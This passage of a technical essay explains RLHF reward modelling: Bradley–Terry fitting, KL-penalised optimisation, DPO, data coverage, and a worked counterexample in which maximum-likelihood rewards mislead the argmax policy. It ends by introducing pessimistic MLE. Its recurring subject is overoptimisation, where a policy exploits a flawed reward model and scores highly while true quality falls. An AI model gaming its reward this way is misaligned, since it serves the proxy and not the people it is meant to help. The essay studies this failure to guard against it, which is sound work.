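# RLHF against a maximum-likelihood reward model without pessimism: worst-case failures, guarantees and tests

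## How the standard pipeline fits a reward model and optimises against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly under the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) names 2017 experiments on agents in Atari games as the main early reference. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

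A reward model is an estimate from a limited number of noisy comparisons. The usual procedure picks the reward function under which the recorded comparisons are most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE), then optimises the language model as if the fitted scores were correct. Statisticians who study decisions from limited data have an alternative called pessimism, which lowers the scores of options that the data support poorly. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF needs this correction, and much of the disagreement comes from easily overlooked details of the pipeline.

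### From a pretrained model to a set of comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage pipeline that later work treats as the template. It was used to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3. Lambert still presents the three stages as the canonical recipe, although developers have since added more rounds and other kinds of reward.

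A pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions of the same sort. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a given prompt. The fine-tuned checkpoint becomes the *reference policy*, written π_ref, and later stages measure how far training has moved the model from it.

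Next the developer samples several responses to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts at this stage and had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same prompt are correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in training. The judgements are also noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time.

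Most of the responses that labellers compared came from the supervised policies, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers therefore saw plenty of the responses that the reference policy often produces, but they would almost never see one that it produces with a probability of one in a million.

### Fitting the reward

The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

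P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Suppose a has reward 2 and b has reward 1. The gap is 1, and the model predicts that a wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Fitting runs the calculation backwards. The data consist of prompts, each with a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and maximum likelihood chooses the reward function r̂ that minimises

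L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

With a gap of 1, a labeller who picks a adds 0.31 to the sum behind this average and a labeller who picks b adds 1.31, so choices that the model gives a lower probability add more. If seven of ten labellers pick a, the loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.7, which is a gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

When a pair has only one label, no finite gap minimises the loss. If the labeller chose a, widening the gap always lowers the loss (0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) keeps the gap finite by bounding the size of the reward parameters. In a neural network, parameters shared with other prompts and a limited number of training steps restrain the gap, so its final value depends more on those choices than on the one label.

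The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* and add that such a shift also does not change the optimal policy of the next stage, so leaving the constant undetermined does no harm by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the constant by convention, shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

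Reward differences can be chained, so data on a against b and on b against c also inform the gap between a and c. If no chain of comparisons leads to some response d, and d shares no features with the compared responses, then every value of r(d) fits the data equally well, but the reward model will still output a number for d.

In practice the reward model is a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single score. They used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simpler version that keeps the features of each response frozen and fits only a final linear layer, so that r(x, y) is a weighted sum of known features. In a cross-validation experiment on InstructGPT data, reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data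 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 69.6%. These accuracies are respectable compared with how often labellers agreed with each other, but they are averages over the kind of pairs that the sampling produced, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on responses that it seldom or never produced.

Two other sources of error do not depend on the amount of data. First, the Bradley–Terry model places all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent a population that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a more general preference model that does not assume a hidden reward. Second, the labellers may judge responses by different criteria from the ones that matter. During InstructGPT's training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness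 and harmlessness first, because these were what the team really cared about. Pessimism about sparse data would not correct this mismatch, since more comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the fitted reward.

### Optimising against the fitted reward

In the last stage the policy answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts probability towards high scores. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever response the reward model happens to score highest. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for leaving the reference policy:

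maximise over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref; some papers write η = 1/β instead. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit *overoptimisation*, the fall in true quality while the score under the learned reward still rises. Rafailov and colleagues similarly say that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and that it also preserves variety in the output.

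This step is *plug-in optimisation*, meaning that it uses the fitted r̂ in place of the true reward. The objective does not account for how many comparisons a given score is based on.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its fitted reward.

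Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives A 60%, B 39% and C 1%, and their fitted rewards are 1, 2 and 5. With β = 2, the numerators are 0.60 · e^0.5 ≈ 0.99, 0.39 · e^1 ≈ 1.06 and 0.01 · e^2.5 ≈ 0.12. Dividing by their sum of 2.17 gives about 46%, 49% and 6%. With β = 0.5, the exponents are 2, 4 and 10, and C's probability rises to about 90%. Suppose the fitted rewards are correct for A and B, but C's true reward is 0.

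| Policy | A | B | C | Mean fitted reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 46% | 49% | 6% | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 2 the true reward rises slightly, because the policy moves weight from A to B and C remains rare. At β = 0.5 the fitted score more than triples, but the true reward falls sharply. If the fit had instead underrated C, giving it a reward of −5, the error would have done almost no harm, because it would only have suppressed a response that the model hardly ever produced. Optimisation shifts probability onto overrated responses and away from underrated ones, so the errors do not average out.

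Developers cannot apply the closed form directly to a language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible text, so they approximate the optimum with gradient steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples responses and raises the probability of those that score higher than a separately trained value model predicted. Clipping limits how far one update can go. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the value model is often as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no value model, because it samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each score with the others in the group.

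The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains both a clip and a KL penalty. The clip limits the distance from the policy that generated the current batch, but small changes can still add up over many batches. Only the KL term refers to the fixed reference policy. Real training can also include terms that the closed form above leaves out. The default InstructGPT models, for instance, were trained with an extra term that rewarded good prediction of ordinary pretraining text.

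Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the closed form gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on such differences. We can check this with the table. At β = 2, B's probability rose by a factor of 1.252 and A's fell by a factor of 0.759, and 2 · ln(1.252 / 0.759) ≈ 1, which is the gap between their fitted rewards. DPO puts this expression for the reward into the maximum-likelihood loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no sampling during training. The resulting policy is the KL-penalised optimum of a reward fitted by maximum likelihood, so DPO is plug-in optimisation in one step. This equivalence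 assumes exact optimisation and a set of candidate policies that matches the set of candidate rewards. With real networks, DPO and the two-step pipeline can produce different policies.

### Two policies that go by the name "greedy"

The theoretical literature uses "greedy" for two different plug-in policies. Zhu and colleagues mean the policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, shown in the last row of the table. Wu and colleagues mean the policy that optimises the KL-penalised objective with the estimate used "as is", which corresponds to the rows with β = 2 and β = 0.5. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, states that greedy in this sense does not mean choosing responses deterministically. Clearer names are *argmax policy* for the first and *KL-penalised plug-in policy* for the second, which is randomised.

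The difference between the two matters for proofs because an argmax policy can put all its weight on a response that the reference policy gave once in a million times, while the KL-penalised policy can change a response's probability only by a bounded factor. Wu and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL-penalised policy can raise or lower the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.05, where it barely restricts the policy.

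The performance measures also differ. Zhu and colleagues measure *sub-optimality*, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Wu and colleagues subtract each policy's KL penalty from its true reward before comparing, which can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the three-response example, the best policy by true reward always gives B and earns 2. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/0.39) ≈ 0.94, so with β = 2 its penalised value is about 0.12, against 1.38 for the reference policy. A guarantee on the penalised measure means the learned policy comes close to the best compromise between true reward and staying near the reference policy. How good that compromise is depends on β and on the reference policy.

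### Coverage, pessimism and where the data come from

A visitor is choosing a restaurant from old reviews. The Swan has 400 reviews that average 4.5 stars, and the Anchor has two reviews, both with five stars. A visitor who treats these averages as the true ones, as plug-in optimisation does, chooses the Anchor. If the true averages are 4.5 for the Swan and 3.8 for the Anchor, and no other restaurant is better than the Swan, the choice has a sub-optimality of 0.7 stars.

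A pessimistic visitor ranks restaurants by the lowest value that is still plausible given the reviews. If individual ratings scatter by about one star, a margin of two standard errors is 0.1 for the Swan and 1.4 for the Anchor, so this visitor compares 4.4 with 3.6 and chooses the Swan. The pessimist needs plenty of reviews for only one good restaurant, whereas the trusting visitor needs plenty for every restaurant in town, because any restaurant with few reviews may have a high average by luck. However, if the Anchor really does deserve its five stars, the pessimist misses it.

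The *coverage* of a choice is how well the reviews inform us about it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage for language models by a coefficient, the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the responses that policy π produces, assuming that the compared responses came from the reference policy. A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6, and one that always gives C has a coefficient of 100. The KL-penalised policy has a coefficient of 1.3 at β = 2 and 80 at β = 0.5. *Single-policy coverage* requires a small coefficient only for the good policy we compare against, here the one that always gives B. *All-policy coverage* requires a small coefficient for every candidate policy, so it fails here because of the policy that always gives C.

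Zhu and colleagues use a finer measure of coverage based on features, under which a rare response can still be well covered if it resembles common ones. Their pessimistic method considers all reward functions within a statistical margin of the fitted one, scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the method measures rewards relative to a baseline. The restaurant example needs no baseline because stars are on an absolute scale.

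The visitor's problem is *offline* because the choice relies on a fixed set of reviews gathered beforehand. In an *online* procedure, the visitor could eat at the Anchor, be disappointed and add a review. For language models, this means sampling responses from the current policy, asking people to compare them, and refitting the reward model. A pipeline that runs PPO or GRPO against a frozen reward model is still offline in this sense, because it samples new responses but collects no new human judgements. InstructGPT was partly online, since Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the comparison and optimisation stages with a newer policy, but most of their comparisons came from supervised policies.

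Huang and colleagues point out that overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still score the optimised policy's responses wrongly, because the old comparisons did not include them. Collecting new comparisons online helps because people then judge those responses, but it is expensive, and Huang and colleagues consider it impractical in many settings.

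Zhu and colleagues proved that the argmax policy, which treats the fitted reward as true and maximises it, can fail at every sample size. They interpret the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a form of pessimism that guards against such failures, but Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak to count as pessimism. Wu and colleagues proved that the plug-in policy, which also treats the fitted reward as true, needs no pessimism when performance is measured with the KL penalty included.

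## A proof that the standard method can fail however much data there is

Zhu and colleagues prove their result about the argmax policy with a *linear bandit*, a problem in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their example has one prompt and four possible responses. For some such problem and some way of sampling comparisons, the argmax policy has an expected sub-optimality of at least 0.1 at every number of comparisons n above 1 (Theorem 3.9). On the same problem, the sub-optimality of their pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

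### Four responses and two kinds of comparison

Three features describe each response, and their true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Having the first feature lowers a response's reward by 1, and having the second raises it by 0.1. None of the four responses has the third feature, so its weight matters only because Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and the weight vector to have length at most 2.

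| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

The features are abstract in the paper. As an illustration, suppose the first is an invented citation and the second is a short summary at the end. Then a1 has both, a2 has only the invented citation, a3 has neither, and a4, the best response, has only the summary.

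The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one comparison of a2 with a3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each label depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The responses a1 and a2 differ only in the second feature, so the first n − 1 labels depend only on θ2. The responses a2 and a3 differ only in the first feature, so the last label depends only on θ1. In the story, almost all the comparisons are between two answers that both contain an invented citation, so their labels show how much people like a summary. Only the last label gives any evidence about whether people mind the citation.

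### When the single comparison goes wrong

The true reward of a2 is 1 below that of a3, so a labeller prefers a2 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If a1 beats a2 in k of their n − 1 comparisons and a2 then beats a3, the log-likelihood is

k · log σ(θ2) + (n − 1 − k) · log σ(−θ2) + log σ(θ1).

Only the last term contains θ1, and it comes from a single label, so the fit raises θ1 until the weight vector reaches its maximum length. Zhu and colleagues do not give the fitted weights, but we can calculate them for large n, when θ2 settles near its true value of 0.1. The weights sum to zero, so θ3 = −θ1 − 0.1, and the maximum length of 2 requires θ1² + 0.1·θ1 + 0.01 ≤ 2. The largest θ1 that satisfies this is 1.36, so the fitted weights are about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46).

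With these weights, a1 scores 1.46, a2 scores 1.36, a3 scores 0 and a4 scores 0.10, so the argmax policy always gives a1. The true reward of a1 is −0.9 and the best response earns 0.1, so the loss is 1.0. If a3 wins the single comparison instead, the same calculation gives weights of about (−1.46, 0.10, 1.36), and the policy correctly chooses a4. By our arithmetic, the expected loss for large n is therefore about 0.27 × 1.0 = 0.27. It does not fall as n grows, because all the extra comparisons are between a1 and a2.

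Zhu and colleagues derive their figure of 0.1 more cautiously. They round the probability of the wrong label down to 0.26, then argue that, when n is above 500, there is at least a 0.5 probability that a2 beats a1 in more than 45% of cases (the true probability of each such win is 47.5%). This keeps the fitted θ2 below 0.5 and the fitted θ1 above zero, so the policy picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1. Multiplying gives 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, which is more than 0.1.

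This step assumes n above 500, but the theorem covers every n above 1. A simpler argument works for all of them. The fitted reward of a1 minus that of a4 is exactly the fitted θ1, and so is the fitted reward of a2 minus that of a3. Whenever the fitted θ1 is positive, the policy must therefore choose a1 or a2 and lose at least 1, whatever the value of θ2. After a wrong label, the fitted θ1 is positive unless the fitted θ2 reaches √2 ≈ 1.41, where the length limit forces the fitted θ1 to 0. For that to happen, a1 would have to beat a2 in more than 80% of their comparisons, although its true chance in each is 52.5%. By our calculation, this is most likely at n = 7, where a1 would have to win all six comparisons, and the probability is still only about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1, so the theorem holds as stated and its constant could be more than twice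 as large.

The generous length limit lets θ1 reach 1.36, but a tighter limit would not prevent the failure. The smallest limit that still admits the true weights is about 1.35, and with that limit the fitted weights after a wrong label would be (0.9, 0.1, −1.0). The policy would still prefer a1, by 1.0 to 0.1, because shrinking an estimate towards zero does not help an argmax policy if the estimate keeps its sign.

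The same problem can arise for methods that soften the labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes gradually replacing each label with the reward model's own predicted probability, so that a rarely seen pair hardly moves the fitted reward. If the fit started with equal scores for all four responses, the single wrong label would still leave θ1 slightly above zero, and the argmax policy would still rank a1 above a4. This is our reasoning about the four-response example, not an experiment from that paper. If the fit instead started with invented citations scored below zero, the ranking could remain correct after training on the softened label.

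### The poorly covered thing is a feature

Zhu and colleagues summarise pessimism as discounting actions that are less represented in the data. That describes many cases well, but in their own example the bad response a1 appears in all but one of the comparisons and the best response a4 appears in none. A rule that marked down responses labellers had seen less often would favour a1.

The data lack information about the first feature. The fit can still rank a4 against a3, because they differ only in the second feature, on which there are n − 1 labels. It cannot rank a1 against a4, because the gap between them depends only on the first feature. By the feature-based measure of coverage that Zhu and colleagues use, a4 is well covered. They print its coefficient as n/(n − 1). Their formula gives the square root of that, but both tend to 1, the best possible value here.

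Coverage is poor, however, under the coefficient of Huang and colleagues, which depends on response probabilities and not on features. If the compared responses came from a reference policy that never produces a4, a policy that always gives a4 has an infinite coefficient. Whether this example has good single-policy coverage depends on whether we trust the features for inferring how people would judge one response from what they said about another. In a linear bandit, this inference is valid by assumption.

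### The fit converges, but only where there are data

A standard result is that maximum likelihood finds the true parameters as data accumulate, and Zhu and colleagues prove a version of it for preference data (Lemma 3.1). The failure is compatible with their lemma because of how the lemma measures error.

Let x_i be the features of one response in comparison i minus the features of the other. The lemma uses the matrix

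Σ_D = (1/n) · (x_1 x_1ᵀ + … + x_n x_nᵀ)

and measures the length of a vector v as ‖v‖ = √(vᵀ Σ_D v). Multiplying this out shows that ‖v‖ is the root mean square of v·x_i over the comparisons. If v is the fitted weights minus the true weights, then v·x_i is the error in the fitted reward gap for pair i. The norm is therefore the typical error in reward gaps, averaged over the pairs that people actually compared. A pair that makes up a thousandth of the data has a thousandth of the weight in the average.

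The lemma states that, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²),

where the norm now uses Σ_D + λI in place of Σ_D. Here d is the number of features, B is the limit on the length of the weight vector and C is a constant. The number γ shrinks exponentially as the permitted rewards grow, because the choice between two responses of very different quality is nearly certain and so teaches us little about the exact gap. If we choose λ in proportion to 1/n, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n.

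The proof combines two facts. First, the average log loss curves upwards around the true weights, at a rate of at least γ, in every direction in which the compared pairs differ. Second, the slope of the loss at the true weights is an average of n independent noise terms with mean zero, so it is probably small, of order √(d/n). The fitted weights have a loss no higher than that of the true weights, so they can't be farther away than the point where the upward curve cancels the reduction in loss from the slope. If no pair differs in a given direction, the loss is flat in that direction and the proof doesn't limit the error. If only one pair out of n differs in that direction, the curvature is of order 1/n and the limit is very loose.

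In the four-response example, Σ_D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/n, (n − 1)/n and 0. After a wrong label, the error in the weights is about (2.36, 0, −2.36), which has a Euclidean length of 3.34 at every large n. In the lemma's norm (leaving out λ), the third coordinate contributes nothing and the first contributes 2.36/√n, which is 0.24 at n = 100 and 0.024 at n = 10,000. The fit therefore converges in this norm at the rate the lemma guarantees, while the error in θ1 stays the same and the policy keeps choosing a1. We calculated these figures ourselves from the paper's definitions.

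The same thing happens without linear features. Wu and colleagues apply maximum likelihood to a general preference model, which predicts directly how often one response beats another. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in these predicted probabilities over the n training pairs sum to at most log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate models. This bound does not grow with n, so the average squared error per pair must vanish as n grows, but the prediction for one pair can remain badly wrong. In the four-response example, the fit predicts that a2 beats a3 with probability 0.80, while the true probability is 0.27, a squared error of 0.28. With δ = 0.05, the bound is at least log 20 ≈ 3.0 even with one candidate model, so it always allows an error of this size.

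Held-out comparisons sampled the same way would not reveal the error either, because with n = 10,000, only about one test pair in 10,000 would involve the first feature.

Real reward models are neural networks, and the available guarantee for them is weaker still. Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to non-linear rewards with bounded slope and curvature, but the new bound contains a term that depends on the curvature and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term. Their analysis therefore does not guarantee convergence in the non-linear case, even on the pairs that people compared, although it shows that with unlimited data the true parameters minimise the expected loss.

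### A simulation of the same example

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the four-response example, varying n from 10 to 500 and repeating each sample size 100 times. As n grew, the error of the fitted weights, measured in the data-weighted norm, fell, but the policy that maximised the fitted reward remained bad. The pessimistic policy was computed from the same fitted weights, and its sub-optimality fell towards zero.

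We can roughly predict the argmax curve because the policy in effect treats each feature separately. It includes the first feature when the fitted θ1 is positive, which adds 1.0 to the loss, and leaves out the second when the fitted θ2 is negative, which adds 0.1. The fitted θ2 is negative by chance about 44% of the time at n = 10 and about 13% at n = 500. The expected loss is therefore about 0.31 at n = 10 and 0.28 at n = 500. An average over 100 repeats would vary around these values by about 0.04.

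The simulation covers sample sizes up to 500 and the printed proof covers those above 500, so the simulation is a useful check on the part of the theorem that the proof leaves out. We cannot use it to estimate how often real preference data resemble the example, because the researchers chose both the rewards and the comparisons to produce the failure.

### The design changes as n grows

The proof uses a different sampling design for each n. Each design compares a2 with a3 exactly once, so this pair makes up a tenth of the data at n = 10 and a millionth at n = 1,000,000. The proof therefore does not show that a developer who keeps collecting comparisons in the same way may never recover.

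Suppose instead that 1% of the comparisons are always between a2 and a3. The fitted θ1 is then positive only if a2 wins most of these comparisons. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this.

| Total comparisons n | Comparisons of a2 with a3 | Chance that a2 wins most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 27% |
| 300 | 3 | 18% |
| 500 | 5 | 12% |
| 1,100 | 11 | 5% |
| 2,100 | 21 | 1% |

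Since a wrong majority loses about 1.0 in reward, the last column is also roughly the expected loss as a percentage of one point of reward. Under a fixed design the argmax policy recovers quickly, but in the proof's design the chance of a wrong majority is still 27% at n = 2,100.

An earlier result on direct rewards is worded more carefully. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) considers a fixed dataset in which each entry records an option and a noisy reward for it, and a rule that picks the option with the highest average reward. In its example, the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, and inferior options give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain only one trial of some inferior option and that trial gave 1, that option has the highest average and the rule selects it. The paper proves that for every sample size N of at least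 500 and every loss ε below 0.3, *there exists* a problem of this general kind in which the rule loses at least ε on average, even though the best option supplies at least 91% of the data in expectation. The problem may depend on N, because the statement fixes N first. We should likewise read Theorem 3.9 as allowing the sampling design to depend on the sample size, although its four responses and their rewards stay fixed.

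The changing design is still worth taking seriously because human language has a long tail, and a larger preference dataset will probably include unusual features that a smaller one lacked. If so, datasets of every size will have some features covered by only about one comparison, though which features these are will change. The argmax policy also searches over all of them at once. If ten harmful features each have their own single comparison, with the same 27% chance of a wrong label, the chance that at least one label is wrong is 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%. This calculation assumes that the reward model learns about each feature separately. A large pretrained model may generalise from similar features that it has seen often, which would make such errors rarer.

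The theorem also covers only the argmax policy. Zhu and colleagues list this first among the open questions in the conference version of the paper. They note that in practice developers use the reward to fine-tune an existing policy, and that a fuller theory would have to cover the whole procedure. The example has no reference policy or KL penalty, so it does not by itself show that the KL-penalised plug-in policy fails.

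Zhu and colleagues write that earlier experiments on overoptimisation had already shown the failure of maximum likelihood. Those experiments may well involve the same mechanism, but true quality can also fall during training for other reasons, such as a reward model that is too small to represent the true reward. The theorem rules out these other reasons by assuming that the reward model has exactly the right form.

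### Worst cases and typical cases

Theorem 3.9 is a worst-case result. Its counterexample refutes any claim that the argmax policy is safe whenever the data cover the best policy. The theorem does not show how common such problems are, and its 0.1 is not an estimate of the loss a developer should expect.

The worst case also depends on the set of problems considered. A mirror image of the example has true weights (1, 0.1, −1.1), so people like the first feature as much as they disliked it before. Now a1 is the best response, with a reward of 1.1. The single comparison comes out the right way 73% of the time, so for large n the argmax policy again loses about 0.27 on average. A rule that ignored this comparison and always gave a4 would lose nothing in the original problem but 1.0 in the mirror image. The argmax policy therefore has the smaller worst-case loss over the two problems. Zhu and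 colleagues obtain the opposite ranking because they consider only problems in which the data cover the best policy, which excludes the mirror image.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that, for direct rewards and with no condition on which option is best, the worst-case loss of every method is at least of order 1/√m, where m is the number of times the data include the least-sampled option. If that option appears only once, no method can guarantee a small loss, however much data there is on the others. The paper also shows that rules that add a suitable bonus for uncertainty and rules that subtract a penalty for it both attain this limit up to a constant, and that which of them does better depends on the problem. The reason to prefer pessimism therefore comes from the additional assumption that the data cover a good policy, not from the worst case over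 all problems.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) instead averages over problems. It assumes a prior distribution over the unknown reward parameters and measures the expected loss over both the prior and the data. By this measure, the best policy picks the option with the highest posterior mean reward, and no pessimistic policy can beat it. Given any dataset, that option has the highest expected reward, so no other choice can do better on average over datasets.

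This does not justify the argmax policy of Theorem 3.9, because a posterior mean is not a maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose that the original problem and its mirror image are the only two possibilities and are equally likely beforehand. After a2 beats a3, the mirror image has a probability of 73%, and the Bayesian policy chooses a1, as the argmax policy does. Both policies lose 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 for always giving a4.

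If the mirror image has a prior probability of 10%, the same label raises it to only 23%. The posterior mean of θ1 is then about −0.54, and the Bayesian policy chooses a4 whichever way the comparison went. Its average loss is 0.10, while the argmax policy still loses 0.27. The Bayesian policy disregards the label in this way whenever the prior probability of the mirror image is below 27%. So if most features that seldom appear in preference data are harmful, for instance because the reference policy has already learned to avoid bad answers, maximum likelihood does worse than necessary on average as well as in the worst case. Trusting the single label is the right decision on average if harmful and helpful rare features are about equally common.

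## What pessimism guarantees, and what it costs

In the four-response example, the argmax policy relies on a weight that the data hardly constrain. Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, *pessimistic MLE*, which fits the same weights to the same comparisons and differs only in how it turns them into a policy.

### The method

The method first forms a *confidence set* containing every permitted weight vector θ within distance f of the fitted θ̂, measured in the data-weighted norm of Lemma 3.1. The radius f is the lemma's error bound, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

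The method then gives each policy π its lowest value under any weights in the set:

Ĵ(π) = min over θ in the set of θᵀ(φ_π − v).

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of π's responses, and v is a fixed baseline vector. The method then picks the policy with the highest Ĵ.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with many comparisons and long in directions with few. If we ignore the limit on the length of the weights, the minimum has a formula:

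Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f · √((φ_π − v)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ (φ_π − v)).

The first term is the ordinary fitted score and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The square root measures how poorly the data cover the policy relative to the baseline. When λ is small, a direction that appears in only one of the n comparisons contributes a factor of about √n to the square root.

In a plain bandit, where each option has its own average reward and the options share no features, the same idea is called the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to introduce pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts it with optimism, the usual principle for online learning, where giving uncertain options a bonus can improve later choices because trying those options yields information.

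### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.2 states that, for any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) · √((φ_π* − v)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ (φ_π* − v)),

where J is the true expected reward, π* is the best policy and π̂ is the learned one. The first square root, times C, is the radius f, and the second is the coverage of the best policy. No other policy's coverage appears.

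To prove this, let J′(π) be the true value of π minus the true value of the baseline. The loss then splits into three differences:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The middle difference cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. The last cannot be positive if the true weights are in the confidence set, because the minimum over a set is no higher than the value at any of its members. The first difference is the amount by which the method underestimates π*. Both the true weights and the worst-case weights lie within f of θ̂, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this amount is at most 2f times the coverage of π*. The constant C includes the factor of 2.

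The same split shows where the argmax policy goes wrong. If we replace Ĵ with the fitted value, the last difference becomes the amount by which the fit overestimates the chosen policy's value. The coverage of the best policy does not bound this amount.

In a plain bandit, if every option's true value lies within its margin of the estimate, the LCB rule loses at most twice the margin of the best option. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* calls this inequality folklore. In the restaurant example, the Swan's margin was 0.1 stars, so the pessimistic visitor would lose at most 0.2 stars, however few reviews the other restaurants had.

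### Why the method needs a baseline

The baseline v keeps the method from penalising uncertainty that has no effect on the choice. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight, but that weight also cannot affect which response is better.

With the baseline v = 0, the coverage term for the response (1, 1) is about 1/√λ, which is 100 at λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the response differs from the baseline by (0, 1), and the coverage term is at most 1. The guarantee is useful only with the second baseline, even though the data are the same.

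### The four responses again

We now run the method on the four-response example with v = 0, which is also the feature vector of a3. We calculated the figures in this part ourselves. The largest feature vector has length L = √2 and the weights have length at most B = 2, so the lemma's formula gives γ = 1/(2 + e^−2.83 + e^2.83) ≈ 0.053. Zhu and colleagues do not specify the constant C, so we take C = 1. With d = 3, δ = 0.05 and a negligible λ, the radius f is about 46.5/√n.

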